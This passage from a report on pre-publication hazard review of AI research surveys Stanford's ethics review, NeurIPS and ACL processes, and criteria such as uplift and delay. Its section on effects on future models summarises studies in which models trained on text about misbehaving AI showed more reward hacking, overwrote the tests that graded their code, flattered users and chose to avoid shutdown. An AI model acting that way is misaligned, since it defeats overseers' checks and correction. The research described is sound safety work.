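By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. In a letter to the National Science Foundation signed by the review's organizers, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the risk of deliberate misuse came up in 61 percent of HAI projects. In the first year, the figure for the seed proposals was at most 51 percent, the total if no proposal appeared in both the applicants' count and the panel's. Generative AI may explain some of the increase, as may changes in how the staff classified the risks or prompted applicants to think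 about them.

The letter's best example is a proposed algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. While reading the sample risks in the ESR's instructions, the researchers realized that someone could use the tool to design poisons, much as Urbina's team had done in its test with nerve agents. They promised to publicize the tool's intended uses and monitor who used it. The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR for advice. The ESR then started work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

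In a letter to the foundation, the organizers wrote that when no feasible safeguard is enough, they tell the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. They did not say in the letter how often this has happened.

Stanford HAI still required the review in 2026. In *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due on 18 August, it offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and asked applicants for a one-page ESR statement. The panel's recommendations were one of the selection criteria.

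Evidence of adoption elsewhere is thin and comes mostly from Stanford. Stanford University (2023) claimed that other programs on campus were exploring the review and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily reported that the board had also received requests to look at projects outside the grant process. No other university seems to have published results from a similar review. The European Union had a similar review in its Horizon 2020 research programme, but did not copy it from Stanford. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and the review covered all proposals in line for funding.

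### Reviewing a project before it has results

The ESR reaches teams while they can still easily change their plans, whereas conferences that ask about ethics see the work only when it is finished. Tying the review to funding also brings in researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion. One engineer told the interviewers that his group had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology so they wouldn't be embarrassed by missing an obvious one.

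The drawback of reviewing proposals is that nobody knows the results yet. If the voice-cloning team had applied for one of these grants, it would have proposed a way to synthesize speech from less data, and a good panel would have raised the risk of fraud and asked for a watermark. The panel could not have told the team to remove the settings that fooled three banks, because the team had not found them yet.

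A second review at the end of the project would help. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing a report on research ethics committees, recommends that these committees experiment with reviewing high-risk AI projects at several stages. The ESR's founders planned to ask for a short update with each annual grant report. The 2026 call requires a final report with the findings and a list of publications within 30 days of the end of the project, when some of the papers may already be public. It does not mention an updated risk statement.

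Applicants also have a reason to play down serious risks when they are asking for money. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which a British funder required nanoscience applicants to submit a list of risks. Most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Stanford's panel partly corrects for this, since it found new issues in 26 of the 35 seed proposals, but it still relies on the team to describe the project accurately.

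The review's largest gap is work that doesn't need the grant. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can find funding elsewhere. That is a fair defence, but it also means a team with an alarming project can avoid the panel by applying to another funder. Some hazardous studies also cost very little. Sending a few patches to Linux takes an email account and some skill, so withholding a grant would not necessarily have stopped Wu and Lu. A Stanford-style panel would at least have been allowed to ask how the experiment might affect the maintainers and everyone who relies on their software.

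### What language researchers did on their own

Outside such schemes, academics mostly had to handle misuse themselves. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The survey ran from April to June 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, so it records the field's habits when few outsiders used its tools.

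Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 77 percent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. When asked about preventing misuse, 31.8 percent said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7 percent tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, though they did not explain how they could tell. Others wrote ethics statements or limited access to what they had made. Respondents tended to discuss misuse when choosing a project or writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper.

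Only 37.5 percent of respondents were positive about the support they got from their institutions. The sample was small, largely European and North American, and probably more interested in the subject than most researchers, so the field as a whole may have done even less. Not all respondents were sympathetic, though, and one wrote, "Please don't ruin science."

Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to draft a checklist of eight questions for authors. Four ask whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The last asks whether the institution's ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it, and researchers at most American universities would have to answer no.

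## Conferences, journals and preprint servers

Few universities check whether papers could be misused, so conference or journal reviewers are usually the first outsiders to review an academic paper on AI. By then the paper may already be public, because authors often post a preprint around the time they submit. A conference that rejects a hazardous paper may therefore deny its authors some prestige without preventing the information from spreading.

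### What a refusal can still stop

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, states in its main track handbook that posting a preprint with authors' names on it will not lead to rejection (NeurIPS, 2026). The rule lets researchers put a date on their work and share it promptly. If the voice-cloning team had posted its paper in early May 2026, with the bank settings in the appendix, fraudsters would have had the settings for two months before the main ethics review period, which ran from 6 to 20 July.

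Authors can make a rejected paper public on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, in the two weeks after the decision. The rule makes no exception for papers rejected on ethical grounds.

Anonymity rules also make it hard for reviewers to judge counterfactual uplift. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so NeurIPS tells them not to look for a preprint of it. But judging uplift requires knowing whether the dangerous details are already public, so somebody else would have to check.

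Rejection by a conference or journal can still do some good after a preprint is public. Partnership on AI pointed out that researchers depend on formal publication for jobs, tenure and grants, so the prospect of rejection may influence what they put in a paper. Preprints also often leave out material that could be released later. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks eight levels of availability, from a mere idea, through pseudocode and a detailed paper, to source code and a ready-made product. *ReviewGuard*, for example, gave reviewers 100 samples of its data, with the full dataset and code planned for release once the paper was accepted. In such cases, a conference can still ask researchers to hold back the riskiest files.

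### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Ordinary reviewers were to judge only the technical contribution. Papers that raised ethical concerns went to a second group of reviewers with expertise in ethics and machine learning. Michael Littman, quoted in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), said that acceptance would also depend on a positive assessment from this group.

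The next year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*). It also gave ethics review a gentler purpose. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". Samy Bengio was one of the two ethics review chairs. Every flagged paper now went to ethics reviewers, even if it was likely to fail on technical grounds, so that its authors could learn from the comments. The few serious cases went to the conference's chairs, who could make acceptance conditional on changes.

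NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in 2023. That year it also began requiring main-track reviewers who flagged a paper to name at least one area of concern (NeurIPS, 2023).

Under the 2026 rules, a review goes roughly as follows:

1. The authors complete the checklist and submit it with the paper. They should consider possible harms to society, but they don't need a separate section on them.
2. A reviewer, or the area chair who supervises the reviewers, can flag the paper. The form lists eight areas of concern, including safety and security, deception and harassment, and human rights. A flag means that the concern would justify rejection if it turned out to be right.
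3. Ethics reviewers examine the concern. They are volunteers who put themselves forward and take up to five papers each. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) asked them to decide whether the concern was valid, look for others, and judge whether the authors had done enough about the risk. The authors did not have to eliminate it.
4. The authors see the comments, without the ethics reviewers' names, and can respond.
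5. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the whole process, can do so however good the science is.

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS once appeared to have a veto, but their role is now advisory. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) explains that after a past rejection for gross violations, the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

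The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors release the review. This avoids drawing attention to hazardous work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the conference handled a concern, although they can read the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper.

Under the handbook, reviewers should not request an ethics review when the problem is already clear, so some concerns never reach an ethics reviewer. The handbook's two examples are a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which the code forbids, and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. In the second case, the ordinary reviewers and the area chair use their own discretion to ask for a revision or reject the paper, so they may settle a question about dual use without consulting a specialist.

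Under the code, authors should release high-risk models with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, and follow responsible disclosure when they expose a security flaw. They should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. These duties can conflict, and the code has no rule for which comes first. The voice-cloning team could warn the banks and restrict its model, but readers would need the settings to reproduce the finding about the identity checks.

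### The safeguards question

Question 11, the checklist's most direct question about misuse, is whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. "Not applicable", the answer given in *ReviewGuard*, means that the paper poses no such risk.

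The same team gave inconsistent answers to two other questions on the form. Under the question on the Code of Ethics, they wrote that they had identified no negative societal impacts. Under the next question, on broader impacts, they wrote that people might inflate citations to game the system and that editors might rely too heavily on automated scores. Neither impact is grave, but a reviewer who read only the first answer would have missed both. This is only one form, so it does not show how most authors answer.

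The safeguards question is also narrower than a hazard review because it covers only data and models. A team that described a new attack but released neither could truthfully answer "not applicable". The voice-cloning team could answer "yes", describe its watermark and never mention the bank settings. A reviewer might still object to the settings under the Code of Ethics, but only after noticing them in the appendix, which reviewers may not read closely.

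Under the NeurIPS guidance on broader impacts, authors should mention deepfakes if their paper improves the quality of generative models. They need not mention that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. This spares thousands of authors some pointless speculation, but it also means they can follow the guidance without considering the hazard of publishing a generic way to train networks faster, which Conjecture would keep secret.

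NeurIPS tries not to penalize authors for honesty. It tells reviewers that a "no" on its paper checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. Partnership on AI had given similar advice, warning that if reviewers judged a paper only by the risks its authors admitted, authors would learn to hide them.

### Language-technology conferences

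The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology, many of which share a review system called ACL Rolling Review. Reviewers and action editors, who do much the same job as area chairs, can flag a paper but must explain why. Ethics chairs then decide which flagged papers need a full ethics review, which requires only one ethics reviewer per paper. NeurIPS assigned two to every flagged paper in 2021.

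The ethics chairs need to sort the papers first because many flags are mistakes. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complained that most flags arrived with the justification blank or filled with something like "None". They also listed topics that do not by themselves require a full review, including datasets on sensitive subjects such as misinformation, even though these might have dual uses.

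Their test is whether a paper poses an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This saves reviewers from repeating the same warning about every text generator. But each year a slightly more persuasive generator of fake news might pass because the field has already produced many like it, just as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 made each step look small.

ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* are not entirely consistent about misuse. They let ethics reviewers raise a failure to consider harmful applications, but they also advise limiting ethics chairs to issues in "the execution of the research". A chair who followed that advice strictly would not consider misuse at all. In practice, ethics reviewers seem to give much of their attention to how the research was conducted. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most papers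 that ACL's North American conference accepted conditionally that year had to clarify matters such as how the researchers had handled human subjects.

One of ACL's sample reviews comes close to a hazard review. It concerns an imaginary system that would reveal people's sexual orientation or gender identity, sometimes wrongly. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the authors can at best promise not to release their model, data and code. The paper itself might still be published.

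ACL also recommends choosing ethics reviewers from a different country than the paper, since institutions or governments may pressure reviewers. A reviewer in Brazil could probably criticize a Chinese or American surveillance project more freely than a reviewer at the institution that produced it.

FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, does not expect reviewers to provide evidence for an ethical concern (FAccT, 2026). They tick a box to flag a concern, and the program chairs study the paper and may add reviewers who know the subject. This probably produces more false alarms than ACL's rule, but a reviewer with a vague worry is less likely to keep quiet.

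### Journals and preprint servers

Journals faced this problem before AI conferences did. Hagendorff recalls a 2002 paper on synthesizing the poliovirus, which raised fears of bioterrorism. A 2003 statement said that an editor may sometimes "conclude that the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits" and then reject the paper or ask for changes.

A journal can act on that conclusion more easily than a conference, because it has no fixed meeting date and can hold a manuscript while it takes advice. *Science* and *Nature* held the bird-flu papers for months, and *Science* later agreed to tiered access for Microsoft's Paraphrase Project. Holding the flu papers was also more effective in 2012 than it would often be today, because the full manuscripts were not online. bioRxiv, now the main preprint server for biology, did not open until the following year.

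A paper can also attract publicity before an editor decides whether to publish it. In May 2020 a university press release announced that Springer would soon publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A large group of researchers signed an open letter demanding that Springer withdraw the offer to publish it. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and its proceedings, and had been rejected. By then the idea had reached far more people than an obscure conference paper normally would.

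Preprint servers check papers much less than journals do because they exist to post them quickly. Both bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, do basic screening, including for material that might endanger public health. On arXiv, where most machine-learning preprints appear, moderators mainly check whether a submission is a scholarly work in the right subject category, and they do not referee it. A competent paper on how to attack chatbots could easily pass this check.

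A hazard check at arXiv would come earlier than one at a conference and would also cover papers that are never submitted to a conference. But moderators would have very little time for each paper, and authors they turned away could still post their papers on their own websites.

### Whether this is the right place to review

The best argument for reviewing papers at conferences and journals is that the reviewers don't work for the authors' employer. NeurIPS hides a submission from reviewers who have shared an institution with one of its authors in the past three years. Google's executives could order Gebru to withdraw her paper, but they have no such power over a conference's reviewers. Conferences also review every submission, including those from students and small companies that have no internal review.

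Conference review of a company's paper has limited independence, since many referees work for other AI companies. The two chairs of ethics review at NeurIPS in 2026 came from Microsoft Research and Intel. Referees can catch hazards that a company missed or ignored, but they see only the papers that the company lets its researchers submit, not those it suppressed because they were embarrassing.

The main objection is that review comes too late, which *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argued when it proposed Stanford's earlier check. A conference can partly address this by publishing its requirements early. Bengio and colleagues found that some authors had attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately warning the organizations responsible before publication. Authors who know that a reviewer will ask about this have a reason to warn those organizations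 before submitting.

NeurIPS could also ask researchers to delay preprints of high-risk papers. It already regulates some of what researchers do outside the conference, since aggressively advertising a paper under review may violate its anonymity policy. But researchers would have to recognize the risk themselves, and a rival might publish first while they waited.

Volunteers may also lack the right expertise. Of the 105 ethics reviewers that NeurIPS recruited in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, but only 34 in privacy and security. They had little time and often needed to read the whole paper to judge whether the authors had dealt with a problem. Ordinary reviewers, who had to spot the risky papers first, missed some on generating faces and voices. The chairs found these late in the process by searching for keywords. Reviewers might have overlooked the voice-cloning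 paper in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues recommended better guidance for reviewers and an automated search at the start. Recruitment has also improved, and 396 people volunteered as ethics reviewers in 2023. These measures would help the conference find risky papers, but a larger pool may not include anyone who knows how bank fraud works. Partnership on AI's idea of a shared pool of outside experts would address that more directly, if the experts had time.

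Review also shows an unpublished draft to more people, any of whom could leak it. Suppose ten people read it, counting reviewers, chairs and ethics reviewers. If each has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping it secret, the figure Wasil and colleagues used for a company's employees, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 5 percent. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions or use their ideas. It also bars them from putting papers into outside chatbots, though in 2026 it planned an experiment in which reviewers of some papers could use a language model that NeurIPS supplied.

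A leak during review hardly matters if the paper is already on arXiv. The risk falls on careful authors who have kept their work private and must show it to strangers, some of them at rival companies, to get an independent opinion.

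## What reviewers ask: the criteria compared

Most of the questions reviewers ask about a risky paper fall into eight groups, though a NeurIPS referee and a flu expert on a government board would word them differently. Reviewers ask how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, how much the paper adds to what misusers already have, how directly they could act on it, how soon others would find the same thing, what defences exist, whether anyone could undo the damage, and what good the paper would do.

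### Harm and likelihood

Severity is the damage that one successful misuse would do. Hagendorff grades it from minor harm to individuals up to deaths or harm to whole societies. A reviewer can write down a typical bad outcome and the worst realistic one, in deaths or money. For the voice-cloning paper, the typical outcome might be one emptied bank account, and the worst might be several thousand.

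Likelihood of misuse is the chance that somebody will use the work to cause that harm within a stated period. Ovadya and Whittlestone split the path to harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use. Would-be misusers first have to hear of the method and believe in it, and they may also have to persuade a boss. They then need the skill and equipment to turn it into something usable, and they will keep using it only if the results are worth the effort. Voice cloning is easy to deploy because it fits into existing phone scams.

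Judging each step separately also helps answer the argument that a technique must be safe because nobody has misused it. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years by 2019 without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, but a single free app could have changed that.

### What the paper adds

To judge counterfactual uplift, a reviewer asks what the paper would let misusers do that they could not do otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. It therefore helps to picture a specific misuser, such as a fraud gang with one competent programmer who could use the paper's method but not develop it.

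Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude from the estimate the common argument that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, five laboratories could each publish because they expect one of the other four to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that similar work is already in print. That exclusion is harder to defend, since withholding details that are already public protects nobody.

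A text is highly actionable if a misuser would need little else to carry out the harm. A reviewer can judge this by listing the materials, data, skills and money the misuser would still need. This list was long for the bird-flu papers and would be very short for the voice-cloning appendix. Actionability is easy to confuse with uplift, but a recipe that has been in libraries for decades can be highly actionable and give no uplift.

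Reviewers estimate how many months it will take others to find the same thing. The estimate should include both other laboratories and misusers working on their own, though Shevlane and Dafoe would count only the misusers.

### Defences, reversal and benefit

A defence is available if someone can build it, and if the people who need it can afford it and adopt it in time. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast a flaw in a website, which the owner can fix for every user at once, with a weakness in the locks of offices and apartment buildings. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the whole master-key system. The voice-cloning case is closer to the website flaw, at least for the three banks.

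A reviewer can ask whether the release can be reversed and whether the harm can. Money lost to fraud is a reversible harm if a bank can refund the customer, while death is irreversible. A reviewer should be more cautious when neither the release nor the harm is reversible.

Benefit is what readers would gain from the work, including better defences. Reviewers can usefully ask how much of the benefit depends on the hazardous part. For example, doctors wouldn't need to see the bank settings to use the voice-cloning method to help patients who have lost their speech.

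The table also includes two criteria particular to AI, which come next. An organization may use more criteria than it has made public.

| Criterion | Organizations that have used or adopted it | Other proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | US biosecurity board, RAND | Hagendorff, Wasil and colleagues |
| Likelihood of misuse | US biosecurity board, OpenAI for GPT-2, RAND | Ovadya and Whittlestone, Montreal AI Ethics Institute |
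| Counterfactual uplift | OpenAI for GPT-2, Microsoft's Paraphrase team, Stanford's panel | Shevlane and Dafoe, in a narrower form |
| Actionability | US biosecurity board, OpenAI for GPT-2 | Hagendorff, Shevlane and Dafoe |
| Time until others find it | OpenAI for GPT-2, MIRI | Shevlane and Dafoe, for misusers only |
| Available defences | US biosecurity board, Microsoft's Paraphrase team, NeurIPS, RAND | Shevlane and Dafoe |
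| Reversibility | Conjecture | Hagendorff, Ovadya and Whittlestone |
| Benefit | US biosecurity board, OpenAI for GPT-2, MIRI, Anthropic, Stanford's panel, RAND | Wasil and colleagues |
| Acceleration of capabilities | MIRI, Conjecture, Anthropic | Wasil and colleagues |
| Effect on future models | None of these organizations | None of these proposals |

Google and NIST are missing because their known criteria hardly concern misuse.

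### Two criteria particular to AI

MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic all treat the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as a possible reason to withhold research. To judge that risk, a reviewer can ask which developers would change how they train their models after reading the paper, and how much computing they would save.

The other criterion is a text's effect on future models. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, including papers about how these models misbehave. Describing a bad behaviour in public might therefore make later models more likely to show it.

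*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this idea. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. The researchers had a model write two sets of fictional documents, one claiming that Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other that it never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone.

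In the XL model, one of the two most capable, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the second. In a version of Anthropic's Haiku model, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent after the first and fell to 2.9 percent after the second. It did not rise in a model labelled L, and the researchers did not know why. When they added the kind of training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and harmless, the most alarming effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, almost disappeared. Some smaller effects remained, such as a greater tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear about politics.

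The study's main limitation is the amount of text it used. The models went through the first set, about 150 million tokens, three times at the end of their initial training. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, roughly the length of 4,400 papers of 10,000 words each. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary and saw no immediate safety concern for current models.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic design. They trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. The test questions offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1 percent of the training data, raised this to 51 percent. Filtering out most discussion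 of AI lowered it to 31 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent.

The added documents about misbehaving AI made no difference on questions about situations they did not cover. After further training, the model given those documents even did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The whole body of writing about AI therefore seems to matter, but there is no evidence that one more paper does. Secrecy also looks like a poor remedy if adding good examples works better than removing bad ones.

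The criterion makes more sense for large datasets. Both teams released their synthetic documents, including the ones about misbehaving AI. According to their own findings, these files are more likely to be a hazard than the papers. A reviewer could have asked them to keep the files where web crawlers can't collect them.

### When a delay is worthwhile

Most of these criteria can go into one rule. A delay is worthwhile when the expected harm it avoids is greater than the benefit it costs:

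m × s × min(T, R) > b × T

- m is the expected number of extra successful misuses per month if the paper comes out now. It combines likelihood, uplift and actionability.
- s is the average harm from each misuse, in money.
- T is the length of the delay in months.
- R is the number of months before misusers would get the same details some other way.
- min(T, R) is the smaller of T and R, since the delay stops avoiding harm once misusers have the details.
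- b is the benefit lost for each month of delay, in money.

Suppose the voice-cloning team considers holding its whole paper for three months, and take these invented numbers. Publication would lead to four extra frauds a month, each costing the victim $20,000, and fraudsters would need six months to find the bank settings themselves. The delay would prevent $240,000 of harm (4 × $20,000 × 3). If each month of delay costs patients and researchers $50,000 in lost benefit, the delay costs $150,000 in total, so the team should wait.

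Now suppose fraudsters would find the settings in one month instead of six, and nothing else changes. The three-month delay avoids only $80,000 of harm and still costs $150,000, so it is no longer worthwhile. A one-month delay would be worthwhile, because it avoids the same $80,000 and costs $50,000.

Reviewers should do this calculation for each possible decision, since redacting the settings might avoid as much harm as delaying the whole paper while depriving readers of almost nothing. The rule also depends on the delay preventing the frauds rather than postponing them. If the banks would change their checks only after the first thefts, holding the paper without warning them would only postpone the thefts. If the team warns them and they fix the checks, the delay also prevents frauds after publication, which the formula leaves out.

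The formula works poorly for some harms, such as a pandemic or faster AI progress. Nobody can give a reliable monthly figure for these, and a reviewer who tries may end up trusting a number that is mostly a guess.

### Scores, checklists and free judgement

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a scoring method for referees. It starts with a list of specific risks, each weighted by how dangerous its consequences could be. Each reviewer rates the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiplies the rating by the weight, and adds up the results. The paper's score is the average of the reviewers' totals. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the publisher can reject the paper, send it to outside experts, or impose stricter conditions.

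In an invented example, fraud has a weight of 10 and harassment a weight of 4, and a paper passes if its average total is below 30. Two speech researchers rate both risks at 1, so each gives the voice-cloning paper a total of 14. A bank fraud investigator rates fraud at 5 and harassment at 1, for a total of 54. The average is about 27, so the paper passes even though the one reviewer who understands bank fraud thought it very likely.

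Adding up different risks can mislead in a similar way. A paper that risks five nuisances, each with a weight of 2 and a likelihood of 4, scores 40. A paper that risks one catastrophe with a weight of 30 and a likelihood of 1 scores 30, so the less dangerous paper gets the higher score.

The institute admitted that its method could rate a risky paper as safe, and recommended a diverse group of reviewers. Reporting the highest score next to the average would also help, as would sending a paper to the experts if even one reviewer gives a high rating on a grave risk.

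RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* scores likelihood and impact separately, averaging the answers to several questions for each. In its example grid, a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 lead to publishing the results without the methods or sensitive data. RAND warns that such grids work worst for rare events, because chances of 0.01 percent and 1 percent can fall into the same box despite a hundredfold difference. For unlikely but very grave events, it suggests calculating the expected harm directly.

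Checklists are quicker than scores. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You (2026)* includes the same safeguards question as the NeurIPS form, with the answer "none of that applies to our paper". This is probably true of a paper on benchmarks for survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as a death. A checklist reminds authors of questions they might forget, but it doesn't help weigh one answer against another.

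Free judgement handles unusual cases best, since an expert can raise a danger that isn't on the list, but it is also the hardest to check afterwards. A sensible compromise is to use scores only for sorting papers, and to have experts decide the difficult cases and write down their reasons.

### A benchmark of dangerous knowledge

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for measuring what AI models can do. One that covers weapons can itself be hazardous, like the British institute's test questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, faced this problem when they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. (*ICCU (2026)*, a paper that uses the benchmark, gives a total of 3,668.)

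The questions covered knowledge close to the dangerous material instead of the material itself. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped the team check that publication complied with export controls. The team withheld 122 biology questions.

Severity is the strongest argument for keeping the questions secret, since the worst outcome is a pandemic. But the questions give little uplift because much of the material is easy to find online. Actionability is also low, since the right answer to a multiple-choice question is not a procedure. The benefit of publishing is considerable because AI companies kept many of their own tests private, so outside researchers had no common way to compare safeguards. According to *Deep Ignorance (2025)*, researchers now widely use the biology questions for this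 purpose.

The collection is riskier than any single question because it shows which subjects experts worry about, and nobody can withdraw it now. It could also end up in training data and stop being a reliable test.

Publishing most of the questions and withholding 122 still seems right. Li and colleagues also used the withheld questions as a private test and found that two models scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after a procedure for removing hazardous knowledge. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones, though outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the private set.

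The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* explains that researchers often test models on harmless substitutes for weapons work, such as growing low-risk bacteria, partly because a study of the real work might break the law. The resulting lack of evidence adds to the uncertainty about how much AI increases biological and chemical risks.

A benchmark with more detailed contents calls for a different decision, because a complete written answer can be a set of instructions, while a multiple-choice answer key may reveal only a letter. *BioDisclose (2026)* keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts and the most dangerous complete responses out of public release. Researchers can apply for access, much as they can for the Paraphrase data, and may receive only the part they need. The criterion for each item is whether its scientific value outweighs the added risk of misuse. *BioTIER (2026)* sorts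 biological content into three risk sets and recommends extra vetting for anyone who wants access to the most hazardous set, even biosecurity specialists.

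## How well reviewers can foresee misuse

To apply most of these criteria, reviewers have to guess what strangers will do with a paper after it comes out. Sceptics doubt that anyone can do this for basic research. Kaffee and colleagues cite a 2009 article in which Marchant and Pope objected that nobody can predict which scientific advances will have harmful applications, partly because a result's main use may be beneficial. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

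1. Basic results in AI are general-purpose, so the same method can serve many ends.
2. Their harmful uses depend on work that other people do later.
3. Reviewers can see neither the later work nor the uses.
4. A review of basic research therefore can't separate the dangerous papers from the harmless ones.

### Where the argument holds

The first premise, that AI research is general, is true of much of the field. Whittlestone and Ovadya, who wanted the field to take misuse more seriously, agreed that this generality makes early risk assessment difficult. But the premise is false of some of the most worrying papers. The voice-cloning team's method is general, but the team's appendix on three banks' identity checks is useful for little except testing or defeating those checks.

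The second premise also has exceptions. Hagendorff accepts that people can rarely trace the harm from a technology to a single paper, and notes that deepfakes grew out of many small inventions. He still thinks researchers regularly publish findings whose direct abuse anyone could anticipate "with great certainty". His examples of high-stakes research include software that detects people's sexual orientation from photos of their faces. A reviewer can see how a hostile government might use such software without having to imagine any later invention.

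Whether the third premise is true depends on the type of paper. When a paper exposes a specific weakness, a reviewer can name what it would help someone attack, such as a bank or the DNA suppliers' screening software. She can ask the owner how bad an attack would be and how long a repair would take, so she needs very little foresight. When a paper describes a general method, she has no owner to ask. Some papers fall in between. For example, an attack that works on chatbots in general threatens many products, but a reviewer can at least try it on a few.

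The conclusion therefore applies to general methods, and the best-known general method of recent years is a good test of it.

### The transformer in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, where it beat earlier systems and took less time to train. They planned to try it on images, audio and video as well.

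A hazard reviewer at the time could have foreseen that better translation would help spies read foreign messages and help spammers write to foreigners. Free software already did both, so better translation looked likely to give them little extra help. The reviewer had little reason to think of fake news articles or automated hacking. OpenAI's first GPT model was a year away, and the harms people now worry about required far more text and computing power than the translation experiments used.

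Only one criterion from the previous section, the acceleration of capabilities, would clearly have flagged the paper, and it would also have flagged a large part of the field. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements from NeurIPS 2020 and found that 30 percent discussed efficiency. At that rate, about 570 of the 1,898 papers accepted that year would have needed a closer look.

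A stricter rule might cover only large gains from methods that work on several tasks. That would flag fewer papers, but the reviewer still would not have known which of them mattered. A month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a rival design for translation, for which they also claimed a big gain in speed. Little in the two papers showed that the transformer would take over the field.

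The transformer has enormous benefits as well as risks, so people who agree about everything that followed its publication can still disagree about what the reviewer should have done and whether Google should have published it.

### What authors foresaw

The broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 show what researchers were willing to predict about their own work. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for applications papers. This fits the sceptical argument, although NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could opt out.

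The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and discussed misuse in detail. Its authors could examine a working model and draw on their experience with GPT-2, whereas researchers who prove a new theorem rarely have anything comparable.

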